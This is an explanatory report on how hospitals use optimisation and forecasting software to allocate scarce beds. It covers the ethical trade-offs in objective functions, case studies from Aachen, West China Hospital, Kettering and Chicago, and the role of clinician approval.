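# AI-assisted allocation of scarce hospital beds: optimisation, ethical trade-offs and the role of clinician judgement

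## How hospitals allocate scarce beds and where software enters

Hospital bed allocation means deciding which patient gets which bed, and when. Hospital staff call this bed management, which *The Function of Bed Management in Pandemic Times* defines as reconciling the demand for beds with a limited supply. A team of nurses usually does this work. Hospitals and health authorities now also use software that forecasts which beds will free up, scores how ill patients are, ranks them and proposes a bed for each.

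Such software is a decision-support system, which gives a prediction, score, ranking or recommendation to the person who decides. The final allocation is the decision to give a particular bed to a particular patient or to refuse it. A forecast, score or shortlist is a precursor decision, which influences the final allocation but does not itself assign a bed. The extent of that influence is in dispute in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, where a 32-year-old psychologist died in 2026 after waiting about five days for an intensive-care bed. Her family complained that the state's software had scored her illness too low, and the health department denied that the system had harmed her, according to *Brazil*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

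### What makes a bed scarce

A hospital bed counts as available only when there are nurses and doctors to care for the patient, the right equipment is at hand, and the ward treats the patient's illness. Physical beds rarely run out. *Optimizing inpatient bed management in a rural community-based hospital* lists labour markets, space and equipment among the factors that complicate planning, and reports that hospitals have found demand from planned surgery easier to predict than demand from the emergency department.

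Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues expected hospitals to run short of trained staff before ventilators, in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*. The United States had about 62,000 full-featured ventilators and 98,000 simpler ones, plus a national stockpile. Its community hospitals employed about 76,000 full-time respiratory therapists, and California law requires one therapist for every four ventilated patients. At that ratio, therapists working in three shifts could care for at most 100,000 patients a day, so tens of thousands of ventilators would have gone unused.

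Infection control narrows the choice of bed further, because a patient who could infect others needs a side room or an isolation bed. *Developing a Quick Isolation Bed Inquiry System During the COVID-19 Outbreak* describes a Taipei hospital that had 148 isolation beds and was short of staff when the city's cases rose from 27 in April 2021 to 2,745 in May.

A shortage of ward beds also leaves fewer intensive-care beds free, because patients who no longer need intensive care stay there until a ward has room. *Decision Model for Allocation of Intensive Care Unit Beds* (Frej, Roselli and colleagues, 2021) summarises a study of two surgical units by Edenharter and colleagues, which found that the lack of a suitable ward bed was the main cause of late discharge from intensive care.

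### Who decides

On the ward, doctors decide whether patients need to be admitted and whether they are fit to leave. In ordinary times, according to *Ethical Guidance for Hard Decisions* (Aquino, Rogers and colleagues, 2021), specialists make intensive care decisions in consultation with the patient or family. Rich countries normally have enough intensive care beds that specialists seldom have to weigh one patient against another.

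Managers allocate beds across the hospital. All three organisations in *Patient Harm and Institutional Avoidability of Out-of-Hours Discharge From Intensive Care* hold a compulsory meeting every morning on discharges and free beds. A bed manager may then allocate a ward bed, taking into account staffing and demand from planned surgery and the emergency department. *Emergency department crowding* reviews an American study in which a bed manager could admit patients directly to inpatient beds, and a bed director could call in extra staff or put medical patients on non-medical wards. Under this arrangement, admitted patients spent an average of 98 minutes less in the emergency department.

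Allocating beds by telephone can cause delays. During the exercise in *Risk Mitigation Measures Captured by a Tertiary Hospital's Disaster Simulation*, departments had to phone the bed manager before moving any patient. The line was constantly busy, patients queued, and some participants wanted an IT system instead. The hospital in *Impact of New Bed Assignment Information System* built such a system in 2017. Its staff used to phone the wards to ask how many beds would soon be free. The new system collects these numbers, alerts the cleaners, and shows an operator when a clean bed is ready for an emergency department patient, but the operator still assigns the bed.

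A health authority above the hospital level may decide which hospital takes a patient. In Brazil's public health system, a doctor called the regulating physician reviews bed requests and authorises transfers between hospitals. Minas Gerais used to route requests through 13 regional centres, according to Estado de Minas (2026). *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026) reports that the replacement system, Core-MG, orders the state's queue by severity.

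### One patient, from request to bed

Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to an emergency department at night with pneumonia, and by morning she needs intensive care. The intensive care unit has one free bed, and two other patients are waiting for it.

Before the patient arrived, the hospital made its first precursor decision, a demand forecast of how many patients would need beds and of what kind. If the forecast was too low, managers will have let the day's planned operations go ahead, and a surgical patient may now need the bed she needs.

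A discharge forecast adds an estimate of bed supply. It depends on length of stay, the time a patient occupies a bed, which can change with small things such as when the ward round takes place, when take-home medicines are prepared and whether the discharge lounge has space. Schmidt, Geisler and Spreckelsen (2013), in *Decision support for hospital bed management*, objected that most earlier methods relied on a fixed estimate of length of stay and so ignored the uncertainty of recovery. The forecast is also a precursor decision because, although it does not assign beds, staff will not plan around a bed it leaves out.

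A doctor or a program then gives the woman a severity score, a number that summarises how ill she is. Staff use it to order the queue. One such score, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), grades how badly her organs are failing. If staff read a score as a risk of death, it needs to be calibrated, meaning that predicted risks match actual death rates. With a calibrated score, about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent die. A score that works for one disease can fail for another. Raschke and colleagues, cited by Aquino and colleagues, found that SOFA predicted deaths among COVID-19 patients in 18 American intensive-care units less accurately than age did.

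The scores feed a ranking of patients, which is also a precursor decision. Triage means sorting patients by urgency or expected benefit when staff cannot treat everyone at once. Expected benefit is a patient's estimated chance of survival with the resource minus the chance without it. This differs from the chance of survival alone, because a patient who would probably recover on an ordinary ward is very likely to survive intensive care but has little to gain from it. In another study that Frej and colleagues summarise, Shmueli and Sprung applied this distinction to seven months of admissions at the Hadassah-Hebrew University Medical Center and concluded that the hospital's policy did not maximise the survival benefit of its beds.

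Matching pairs people on the list with actual beds. A program that does this needs an objective function, which is the quantity it maximises or minimises, and constraints, which are conditions that every allocation must meet. The same quantity can serve as either. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023), a review of 75 papers, points out that a hospital can fix its number of beds and minimise waiting, or fix an acceptable wait and minimise the number of beds. In the second design, once the average wait is within the limit, shortening it further does not improve the objective.

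An intensive-care doctor, a bed manager or a regulating physician makes the final allocation at the approval stage, by accepting the proposed match or departing from it. A clinician's departure from the software's recommendation is called an override. The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. Kim (2025), in *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine*, found warnings about automation bias in the literature on triage.

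The approver can also lose control of the final allocation. If a match takes effect unless somebody objects in time, the matching step becomes the final allocation. And if the woman's score keeps her in third place for days while higher-ranked patients take each bed that opens, she has in effect been refused a bed without anyone approving the refusal.

A patient's condition will change while she waits for a bed, so staff repeat the score and the ranking. They can also reassess patients who already have a bed. Emanuel and colleagues think it justifiable in a pandemic to take an intensive-care bed from one patient and give it to another with better prospects, and want patients to be told at admission that this could happen. Moving the bed would be a new final allocation, and a refusal for the patient who loses it. The patient, her family or her doctor can appeal by asking someone else to review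 the decision. The reviewer may replace the final allocation, but will struggle to correct a wrong score or forecast if nobody can show it to them.

### Economic, legal and moral criteria

A bed with its staff and supplies accounts for much of a hospital's most complex and expensive activity, according to *Standardizing admission and discharge processes to improve patient flow*, so managers have reason to keep occupancy high. A full hospital spreads its costs over more patients but has no spare capacity for emergencies. Hospitals that earn a fee for each planned operation have a further reason to fill beds. Finances can also affect decisions about individual patients. In a survey of intensive-care doctors in Milan by Giannini and Consonni, cited by Frej and colleagues, 5 per cent reported refusing an appropriate admission for financial reasons. Some designers combine cost and care in a single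 objective function. Esnaashari and colleagues, for example, describe a scheduling model for an Iranian hospital that minimises the sum of vulnerable patients' waiting time and the cost of service. Adding the two together sets a monetary value on waiting time, whether or not anyone has discussed what that value should be.

The law requires equal treatment and reasons for decisions. In 2020, Spain's health ministry cited constitutional rights when it ruled out disability as a ground for rationing. A rule like this fits naturally into a program as a constraint, because no gain in lives or money can justify breaking it. Esnaashari and colleagues argue that a government should have a good explanation for putting one person ahead of another. That is harder to provide when courts have to consider whether the program's score already amounted to the decision.

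The moral criteria for allocating scarce beds are much older than the software. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) examined eight of them, and began by denying that the choice can be purely medical: "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation." Although a prognosis is a fact about a patient, giving the bed to whoever has the better prognosis is an ethical choice.

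Saving the most lives has the widest support. *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that more lives count for more because each life counts equally. Frances Kamm, who is not a utilitarian, argues that tossing a coin to decide between saving one person and saving many would treat the many as if they were one. Counting life-years instead of lives can reverse the choice. Persad and colleagues imagine choosing between one 20-year-old who might live another 60 years and three 70-year-olds who might each live another ten. Rescuing the three would save more lives but half as many years, and they call the right weighting unclear.

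Giving priority to the worst off can mean treating the youngest first, because they have had the least life, or treating the sickest first, because they are in the most danger now, as emergency rooms commonly do. Persad and colleagues reject sickest first when scarcity is lasting, because it ignores what treatment would achieve and passes over people who will be just as ill later. Frej and colleagues describe a simulation of a public health emergency in which Cao and Huang compared four rules. Treating the most serious cases first led to the most deaths and treating the least serious first led to the fewest, though Cao and Huang thought the latter ethically problematic.

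First come, first served and the lottery both aim at equal treatment. Arrival is not random, though the American Thoracic Society has defended first come, first served as "a natural lottery". Persad and colleagues object that it favours people who are well off, well informed and quick to travel, and Emanuel and colleagues add those who live near a hospital. A real lottery avoids this bias and is hard to corrupt, but it ignores the difference between a patient who would gain 40 years and one who would gain four months. Emanuel and colleagues therefore keep it for patients with similar prognoses. They also give health workers priority because these workers can save others. These ethical questions are not settled, and *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* notes that critics dispute the positions of Persad and colleagues in many ways.

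### What official guidance adopted in 2020

Aquino and colleagues collected 21 guidelines from 13 countries for rationing intensive care during the pandemic, using the versions current on 18 June 2020. They left out the United States because others had just reviewed its guidance. Medical societies wrote 11 of the documents, government bodies eight, and universities or hospitals two. Thirteen include an explicit commitment to the greatest benefit for the greatest number. The counts below come from the review's tables, which differ slightly from its text in places.

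| Criterion | Guidelines for | Guidelines against |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term survival | 18 | none listed |
| Long-term survival | 15 | none listed |
| Severity scores | 12 | 1 |
| Age | 12 | 3 |
| Disability | 9 | 1 |
| Blanket exclusion on medical grounds | 9 | 6 |
| First to arrive | 3 | 5 |
| Lottery | 2 | 1 |
| Social worth | 1 | 6 |

The criteria favour patients with the best prognosis and use equal-chance rules mostly to break ties. None of them gives priority to the sickest patients. Software can use the same severity score to apply opposite rules. A high score moves a patient up the queue if the sickest go first, but down it if priority goes to those with the best prognosis.

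Most of the guidelines that address age treat it as one factor among several. Those that address disability include both outright exclusion and frailty scores that take disability into account. The one objection to severity scores came from the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society, which warned that they "do not predict outcomes in individual patients". Aquino and colleagues are also sceptical, because two clinicians can assess the same patient differently, and a score that records whether a patient has another illness but not how severe it is treats different patients as if they were alike. They still accept that in a crisis a score may be the least arbitrary tool available, if somebody audits its effects by age, race and disability.

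Several guidelines contradict themselves. The Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences forbade discrimination by age but excluded patients over 85, noting in a footnote that age predicts outcome. More often, drafters promised both the greatest benefit and fairness to disadvantaged groups without saying what to do when the two conflict. This happens regularly because poorer people more often have other illnesses that worsen their prognosis. A doctor can work with an unresolved guideline by using judgement in each case, but a programmer has to choose a weight or a constraint before the program will run.

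Most of the guidelines recommend that a triage committee apply the criteria. The Australian and New Zealand society and its Austrian counterpart wanted the committee to include the doctors who treat intensive-care patients, while the South African society and the state of Queensland wanted to exclude them. Only three guidelines, from South Africa, Ireland and Quebec, list contestability as a value, although a few others also describe how an appeal should proceed.

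## Matching patients to ward beds

A program that matches patients to beds starts with a table that gives a penalty for each pairing of a patient and a bed. The penalty is higher when the pairing is less desirable, for example because the ward's nurses seldom treat the patient's illness or the bed won't be free for a long time. The program then searches for the set of pairings with the lowest total penalty.

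### Two patients and two beds

Take an invented case with these costs:

| | Bed 1 | Bed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 1 | 2 |
| Patient B | 2 | 9 |

Suppose the program serves A first. Bed 1 suits A best, so A gets it, B has to take bed 2, and the total is 1 + 9 = 10. Computer scientists call this a greedy method because it picks the best available bed for each patient in turn, regardless of who comes next. A program that compares both complete assignments will put A in bed 2 and B in bed 1, for a total of 2 + 2 = 4, which leaves A slightly worse off and B much better off. The greedy method would have reached the same answer if B had happened to come first, because B would have taken bed 1 and left bed 2 for A.

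Suppose that bed 2 is far from A's family, and the designer adds a penalty of 7 for placing A there. The joint assignment now totals 2 + 7 + 2 = 11, so the program chooses the first assignment, which totals 10. The two would tie at a penalty of 6, and with anything lower the program would place A far from the family so that B could have the better bed. No medical record contains the right penalty, because it depends on how much worse B's care may become so that A can have visitors. Whoever sets the penalty is therefore making a value judgement, even if it looks like a technical setting.

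The designer could instead make the rule a constraint, so that A may never go to bed 2. That is a stronger value judgement, since it holds whatever happens to B, and too many such rules can leave the program with no permissible answer. OptaPlanner's *Hospital bed planning*, an example problem for an open-source planning program, gives a weight even to its "hard" constraints, because its data include patients' requirements that cannot all be met. A plan loses 1,000 points for each night that two patients have the same bed, 100 for each night that a patient falls outside a department's age limits, and 50 for each night that a room breaks its sex restriction. At these weights, one double-booked night is as bad as 20 nights in a room for the other sex. A manager who regards mixed-sex rooms as a serious affront to dignity would want a larger penalty for them.

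### The Aachen model of 2013

Schmidt and colleagues designed their program for the university hospital in Aachen, after a change in how German hospitals are paid. Since 2003 hospitals have received a lump sum for each case, based on the average length of stay for the diagnosis. A patient who stays much longer than average can lose the hospital money, and an empty bed earns nothing. Hospitals responded by tying wards less strictly to single clinics, so patients of several clinics now share wards.

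In five interviews, Aachen staff described how they planned admissions. They kept lists of up to 100 patients, sorted by whether they needed a bed within 24 hours, within a week, or later, usually within two months. The hospital's computers showed which resources were free but did not propose assignments.

The new program begins with length of stay. Ward staff enter the date on which they expect a patient to leave and how unsure they are, and they can revise both at any time. The program then calculates, for each coming day, the probability that the patient will still be in the bed. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of occupied beds. If three patients on a four-bed ward have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 of still being there on Friday, 1.6 beds are expected to be occupied and 2.4 free. The forecast changes as soon as staff revise a discharge date. If the forecast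 is biased against one group of patients, that bias also affects how patients are matched to beds.

The final optimisation treats the average number of free beds on a ward, such as 2.4, as if it were certain. Schmidt and colleagues concede that this neglects the variation around the average, but they expected a program that included the variation to take too long to solve.

The program also pools beds. It assigns each patient to a group of beds rather than a specific bed, so a move within the ward does not disrupt the plan. One type of 30-bed ward, for example, is divided into 8 single beds, 10 beds in double rooms for women and 12 in double rooms for men.

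#### What counts as a cost

The cost of admitting a patient to a particular ward on a particular day is the weighted sum of four terms:

- **Affinity** is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the ward suits the patients of a given clinic. The system's administrator sets it.
- **Occupancy** is the share of the ward's beds in use, added up over the days of the patient's stay.
- **Change of occupancy** adds up how much that share rises or falls from one day to the next, because Schmidt and colleagues want to spare patients and nurses the stress of frequent changes.
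- **Delay** is 1/(1 + *p*) × (1 − 1/(1 + *t*)), where *t* is the number of days until admission and *p* is the priority class, from 0 for the most urgent patients to 3 for the least.

For a patient in the most urgent class, the delay penalty is 0.5 for a one-day wait and 0.9 for a nine-day wait. For a patient in the least urgent class, the penalties are a quarter as large. The delay penalty stays below 1 however long the wait, whereas a ten-day stay on a nearly full ward adds almost ten to the occupancy penalty.

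Schmidt and colleagues set all four weights to 1.0 and describe the terms as equally weighted. Their first design requirement was that treatment priority should be the major concern, but in their simulation occupancy made up 69 to 74 per cent of the total cost and delay only 12 to 16 per cent. A term's share of the total is an imperfect guide to its influence, because a cost that is the same on every ward does not affect the choice of ward. Still, equal weights plainly did not make the criteria equally important. Schmidt and colleagues left the search for suitable weights to a further study.

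As printed, the formula would also favour less suitable wards, because a high affinity marks a suitable ward but adds to a sum that the program minimises. Schmidt and colleagues include the occupancy term because hospitals need full wards, but minimising it sends patients to emptier ones. They may have reversed the scales in their software. A hospital that adopted such a formula would have to check the direction of every term as well as its weight.

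The pressure to fill beds comes from a penalty for turning patients away. The model's constraints allow each patient one ward and one admission date, and no ward may exceed its expected free capacity. To ensure that the problem always has a solution, the designers added an imaginary ward with 1,000 beds and a very large penalty for using it. Patients assigned to this ward are in fact turned away, which the authors call a dismissal.

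#### The algorithms and the simulation

With 110 patients, 43 wards and 40 possible days, the program must make up to 189,200 yes-or-no decisions. Schmidt and colleagues compared an exact solver, which looks for the best joint assignment, with three greedy methods. One placed patients with the longest expected stay first, another placed those with the shortest first, and the third placed patients in random order. They also built a baseline meant to imitate the hospital's existing practice.

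They ran these on 226,000 virtual patients, using Aachen's wards and case mix and national statistics on length of stay. The baseline dismissed 74.7 per cent of patients on average, the greedy methods about 43 per cent, whichever order they used, and the exact solver 40.6 per cent. The exact solver took 141 seconds per run on a laptop, against 2.6 seconds for a greedy method. If it reached its limit of 300 seconds, it stopped without assigning anyone, and these timeouts accounted for about 12 per cent of its dismissals in groups of more than 80 patients.

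Schmidt and colleagues therefore recommended the greedy method with random order, as the fastest way to get a nearly optimal result. The average does not show how the order affects individual patients, who may, like A and B, get a good or bad bed depending on who comes first. Random order was chosen for computing speed, but it also settled an ethical question, because it amounts to a lottery for first choice. An urgent patient is no more likely than anyone else to be drawn early, and urgency counts only when the program compares admission dates for that patient.

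An MIT thesis, *Evaluating Learned and Rule-Based Policies for Hospital Bed Assignment*, used simulated patients to look for bed assignments that reduce hospital-acquired infections. Policies that assigned beds to the highest-risk patients first did better in these simulations than purely greedy ones.

The fall in dismissals from 75 to 43 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The baseline and the recommended method both took patients in random order, and differed only in that the baseline left out the costs of delay and change of occupancy. The improvement therefore came from adding those two costs to the formula, not from a better search, and the paper does not explain why the effect was so large. Its reason for leaving them out of the baseline was that human planners usually neglect them, yet the staff interviewed for the study had named treatment priority among the things they considered.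 Nobody compared the program with the decisions of actual bed managers.

The dismissal rates are also unrealistically high, because the simulation considered each patient only once, while a real hospital would try again the next day. The authors assumed that emergency patients had enough reserved beds, and they ignored shortages of staff and operating theatres. They also did not simulate the design's distinguishing feature, the updating of length-of-stay estimates, because they had no reliable data on how staff revise them.

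### When a full ward is the goal

Managers outside Germany also try to keep their wards full. According to *Applications of Hospital Bed Optimization* (2021), the fuller the wards, the more often a new patient finds no bed on the right one. The hospital then postpones the admission or puts the patient on another ward, where nurses treat illnesses they have no training for. Staff also spend much longer looking for a suitable bed.

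A program that only maximises occupancy can misplace or postpone patients, since a patient on the wrong ward fills a bed as well as one on the right ward. The designer has to add a penalty for each misplaced or postponed patient, or limit their number with a constraint.

### Revenue and equity at West China Hospital

West China Hospital in Chengdu has over 4,300 beds, and about 6,000 patients are waiting for planned admission on any given day. Like other Chinese public hospitals, it must treat patients equitably while largely financing itself. In *Data-Driven Models for Capacity Allocation of Inpatient Beds*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to do both. Before individual patients are matched to beds, their program divides each specialty's beds for the day between urgent planned patients, such as those with kidney cancer, and regular ones, such as those with a kidney cyst.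 The hospital's bed schedulers had been using a fixed quota that gave 70 to 80 per cent of the expected beds to regular patients.

The two aims conflict because regular patients often need only a short, simple treatment, which brings in a lot of money for the time they occupy a bed. Admitting many of them raises revenue but leaves urgent patients waiting, and some urgent patients go to another hospital or die at home.

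#### Dividing one day's beds

The simplest of the models treats each day on its own. Economists know it as the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Let *K* be the number of beds, *Q* the number set aside for urgent patients, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ the numbers of urgent and regular patients who turn up. The program chooses *Q* to maximise the expected value of

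*r*₁ × min(*D*₁, *Q*) + *r*₂ × min(*D*₂, *K* − *Q*)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the values of admitting one urgent and one regular patient. The minimum appears because beds beyond the demand stay empty, and patients beyond the quota stay outside. The best division is the one at which

*r*₁ × P(*D*₁ > *Q*) = *r*₂ × P(*D*₂ > *K* − *Q*)

If an urgent admission is worth three times as much as a regular one, as in one of the experiments, the program moves beds to the urgent group until that group is a third as likely to run short as the regular group.

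Zhu and colleagues call *r*₁ and *r*₂, the values for urgent and regular patients, "adjusted" revenue. They always set *r*₁ above *r*₂ to give urgent patients priority, even though a regular patient may well bring in more actual income. The figures therefore combine income with a moral judgement about priority, and a manager cannot tell how much of each is income.

The program estimates demand from past admissions. The more refined version gives more weight to days that resemble the coming one, such as those on the same day of the week. A year of data was enough for the recommended quota to stabilise. A further experiment with artificial patients varied the number of free beds from day to day and compared this method with a fixed quota. The gain was 12 per cent in the smallest unit, 1 per cent at 20 beds and almost nothing above that.

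#### What the model counts as equity

Another version of the model tracks the queue from day to day. It adds up the adjusted revenue and subtracts two costs, which the authors treat as measures of equity. One is a fixed charge for each day a patient waits, with separate rates for urgent and regular patients. The other is a penalty for each extra bed, because the hospital puts surplus patients in corridors, where care is worse and staff are overloaded.

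This is a narrow idea of equity, because a charge per day ignores how the waiting is distributed among patients. One patient who waits 332 days, the longest wait in the data, adds the same charge as 332 patients of the same class who each wait one day. The model also does not account for whether poorer patients wait longer. The records include each patient's type of insurance, but Zhu and colleagues averaged revenue over all types. They acknowledge that they had to simplify both revenue and equity, and that better measures of each have yet to be found.

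#### The data and the results

The urology unit's data cover the working days from January to October 2015 and include 3,507 admissions, 540 cancellations and 260 requests still open. Nearly all of the unit's 140 standard beds were always in use, and it used extra beds on two days out of three. Patients waited 49 days on average.

The best allocation in the study gives urgent patients more beds on Mondays and Thursdays than on other weekdays and holds no beds back for the next day. The hospital was already close to this pattern. Multiplying the averages in the study gives about five urgent admissions on a Monday and four on a Thursday, against two or three on the other days. Zhu and colleagues contrast their result with the hospital's practice, which they describe as admitting more urgent patients on Tuesdays and Wednesdays. Urgent patients did make up a larger share of planned admissions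 on those two days, but the hospital admitted far fewer people then.

The recommendation also seems to be based on a small search. The results cover eleven combinations of settings, and each weekday takes each value from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, exactly once. These combinations look like a sample in which Monday and Thursday happened to do best, and a fuller search might favour other days.

A more troubling problem is that the objective function depends so little on urgent patients. One of the eleven combinations gives them no planned beds, yet it scored 15,482, only 3 per cent below the best score of 15,952. An urgent admission counted for 1.25 times as much as a regular one in this experiment, so replacing urgent patients with regular ones lowers the score only slightly. The quota formula limits urgent patients further. As printed, it starts from their share of the waiting list, about 16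 per cent, and the study's settings can only reduce that figure. The hospital's schedulers were already giving urgent patients between 22 and 35 per cent of planned admissions.

The best policy also depends on the penalty chosen for an extra bed. With a penalty of up to 700, the best policy was to fill every bed each day. At 800 it was better to keep 10 per cent of the available beds for the next day, and from 1,100 upwards, 30 per cent. Zhu and colleagues explain that the penalty should reflect how many spare beds the hospital has and how hard its staff are working. Someone therefore has to express the strain on staff in the same units as revenue. The authors thought the hospital could introduce the simplest model immediately, but they tested their models only on past and simulated data.

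### Kettering and the patient who has not arrived yet

Bed managers have to place patients as they come, without knowing who will arrive in the next few hours. In the example of A and B, without the penalty for distance, suppose that A is already in the emergency department and B will arrive with probability *p*. The expected penalty is 1 + 9*p* if A gets bed 1 and 2 + 2*p* if A gets bed 2. The second is lower when *p* exceeds one in seven. At a probability of 20 per cent, the program would give A the worse bed for the sake of a patient who will probably not arrive. If the forecast is wrong and the true probability is 10 per cent, A has been given the worse bed even though bed 1 had the lower expected penalty.

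*Markov Decision Process and Approximate Dynamic Programming for a Patient Assignment Scheduling* (2024) applies this kind of foresight to whole hospitals. Its model assigns each morning's new patients to wards to minimise the expected daily cost over an unlimited future. It counts available staff instead of physical beds, so it includes the shortages that the Aachen model left out.

Kettering General Hospital, in the English Midlands, tried a simpler way of looking ahead in 2021. Its bed managers, known as the site team, knew from memory which sequence of moves would free the right bed. Andy Callow, the trust's digital chief, told an audience at HTN (2021), a health technology news site, that there is plenty of room for such moves when 80 per cent of a hospital's beds are full, but that they become harder as it fills up. Few people have this skill, and the hospital runs less smoothly when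 they are on leave. In NHS England's *Improving hospital bed allocation using AI*, one member of the bed management staff complained of often hearing that "a bed is a bed", adding "I know it's not".

The hospital spent 14 weeks developing a prototype with the AI company Faculty and the NHS AI Lab. The team had five years of admission records, with names and NHS numbers replaced by codes, and one to two years of data on how patients moved through the hospital. They used these to build a virtual copy of some of its main wards. A Bayesian model, which updates its estimates as data come in, forecast how many patients with particular characteristics would arrive.

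Beds differ in what they offer and which patients they can take. Faculty's data scientist Tara Ganepola explained the method using a toy hospital with four beds on two wards, one surgical and one medical, each restricted by sex. Real bed managers also have to consider oxygen supply, infection control and the clinical skills on the ward, according to *Using AI to improve patient bed allocation decisions in hospital*, an account by the Accelerated Capability Environment, the Home Office programme that brought in Faculty. Ganepola's colleague Mecaela Couper reported that the site team found patients who needed a side room especially hard to place and could not always meet every requirement. An allocation program therefore has to rank breaches of its rules, as OptaPlanner does with weights.

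The developers compared two ways of choosing a bed. They also considered a third, reinforcement learning, but ran out of time. The greedy method picks the best bed for the patient at the moment of admission. Monte Carlo tree search tries out a possible bed, simulates arrivals over the following hours, places those patients too, and records how well the hospital copes. It repeats this many times, mostly for the more promising beds, and recommends the bed with the best results. In the case of A and B, simulating B's arrival often enough would reveal the advantage of bed 2.

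Tree search needs a great deal of computing power, so the team put the greedy method into the interface instead. They also preferred the greedy method because it could show the reasons for its suggestions. An explanation of why a bed suits a patient today is much easier to check than one based on thousands of simulations. The drawback was that the recommendations did not use the forecast, although the screen displayed it. NHS England gives no figures comparing the two methods with each other or with the site team.

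Users of the prototype could enter patients with different needs, see the beds ranked with an explanation, and choose any of them, so the site team still made the final allocation. They had less control over the model. Staff would need to update it for new beds, altered wards or a wave of flu, and NHS England noted that the prototype gave only a limited view of the effects of such changes. The prototype also lacked admission data for some specialties. It suggested beds for patients coming through the emergency department, but transfers, discharges and simultaneous admissions were still listed as next steps.

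Staff at Kettering tested and reviewed the prototype, and the hospital planned to seek money to develop it. NHS AI Lab Skunkworks, the team that had supported it, closed to new projects at the end of 2022. In October 2023 the Accelerated Capability Environment still described the program as a proof of concept, still to be linked to the hospital's patient records. Despite its headline, UKAuthority's *Kettering hospital to deploy AI for bed scheduling* describes a hospital preparing for user tests. None of these accounts reports that the site team used the program to place a real patient.

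University College London Hospitals uses a more limited tool daily. It forecasts how many beds each department will need, whereas a 2022 version could predict only the total for the hospital. One of its developers told Computer Weekly that it was making "a meaningful difference" to the running of the hospital. Staff still decide which patient goes to which bed.

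## Predicting discharges at the University of Chicago

The Aachen program relied on ward staff to estimate when each patient would leave. A discharge model makes this estimate from hospital records. Data scientists at the University of Chicago's hospitals began building one at the end of 2017, hoping to send patients home sooner. The hospitals planned to use its forecasts to allocate case managers' time. Case managers arrange what patients need before they can leave, such as home care or an insurer's approval.

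In the University of Chicago interview *How algorithms can create inequality in health care*, Marshall Chin, a physician and professor of health care ethics at the university, described a plan to use a model to identify the patients most likely to leave early, so that case managers could remove anything that might delay their discharge. The team started with clinical data, then found that adding the patient's postcode made the model more accurate. Patients from poor or predominantly African American neighbourhoods tended to stay longer. Using the postcode would therefore have directed more of the case managers' time to affluent, mostly white patients, although Chin thought the poorer patients should get more help.

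The scholarly account of the case is *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018), by Chin and four Google researchers. It introduces the case as hypothetical and mentions only in its conclusion that it comes from the Chicago hospitals. *How AI Could Further Health Care Inequality* (Nordling, 2019), a report for *Nature*, adds that the team used three years of records and found the problem before the model went into use. In Nordling's version, the hospital would have moved likely discharges up the doctors' priority lists, whereas Chin and his co-authors mention only case managers. None of the three accounts quantifies how much the postcode improved the forecast or how much help it would have diverted, so the size of the harm avoided is unknown.

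The data scientists took the problem to the hospitals' director of diversity, inclusion and equity and to the Diversity and Equity Committee. Together they wrote a checklist for building and deploying models, and the data science unit now works closely with the equity department, according to Nordling. As an example of what a hospital can do, Chin also suggests changing the threshold at which patients qualify for help, so that different groups get equal shares. He and his co-authors do not report that Chicago did this or that a revised discharge model went into use.

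### From the patient's record to the case manager

*Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI*, a 2025 paper, describes a discharge model for a system of 48 hospitals. Every day, the model recalculates how much longer each patient will stay from their demographic details, diagnoses, laboratory results and procedures. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before.

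The prediction window is how far ahead a model predicts. The Chicago model gives case managers a day's notice, while the tool in *Assessing an Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Discharge Prediction Tool* gives them 48 hours. More notice leaves more time to find a home carer, but also more time for the patient's condition to change. Such changes also make existing predictions out of date. NYU Langone, a New York health system, has a tool that predicts which patients will need nursing care after they leave, and its developers made each prediction expire after five days.

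Staff also need a threshold, the predicted probability at which they act on the forecast. A hospital might assign a case manager to every patient whose predicted chance of leaving within two days is at least 60 per cent. Lowering the threshold would include more patients who are about to leave, but also more who are not. If the case managers have time for only 40 patients, the hospital has to set the threshold so that 40 patients qualify.

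In the last step, staff act on the forecast. In the 48-hospital system, case managers use it to arrange follow-on care and authorisations for patients who are about to leave. They need to know which patients will leave, which is much harder to predict than the total number of free beds. A bed manager could use the same forecasts to decide whether tomorrow's planned operations can go ahead, but would need only that total.

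In tests on past data, the model's R² (the share of the variation in the outcome that it accounts for) was about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the group of patients. If remaining stays typically differ from the average by four days, a model with an R² of 0.5 will typically be wrong by about 2.8 days (4 × √(1 − 0.5)).

### An accurate forecast and an unfair result

Suppose two patients have the same illness and the same test results. On clinical data alone, each has a 60 per cent chance of going home within two days, so both meet the 60 per cent threshold. But in past records, 70 per cent of such patients from the first patient's affluent neighbourhood went home that soon, compared with 50 per cent from the second patient's poor neighbourhood. Once the model includes the postcode, it predicts 70 per cent for the first patient and 50 per cent for the second. Both predictions are well calibrated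 and more accurate than the old ones, but only the first patient now meets the threshold and gets a case manager.

The model predicts when patients will leave, but the hospital wants to know whose discharge a case manager could bring forward. Suppose a case manager would raise one patient's chance of early discharge from 70 to 75 per cent and another's from 50 to 70. The second patient would gain four times as much. A patient's chance of survival differs from the expected benefit of intensive care in the same way. A hospital that ignores this difference may free fewer beds as well as treating poorer patients unfairly.

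Whether this was true in Chicago depends on why patients from poor neighbourhoods stayed longer, which the team did not know. Nordling mentions that they may have arrived with more severe conditions or been less likely to get the drugs they needed. A case manager can do much more for someone who is waiting for a home carer than for someone who is still too ill to leave.

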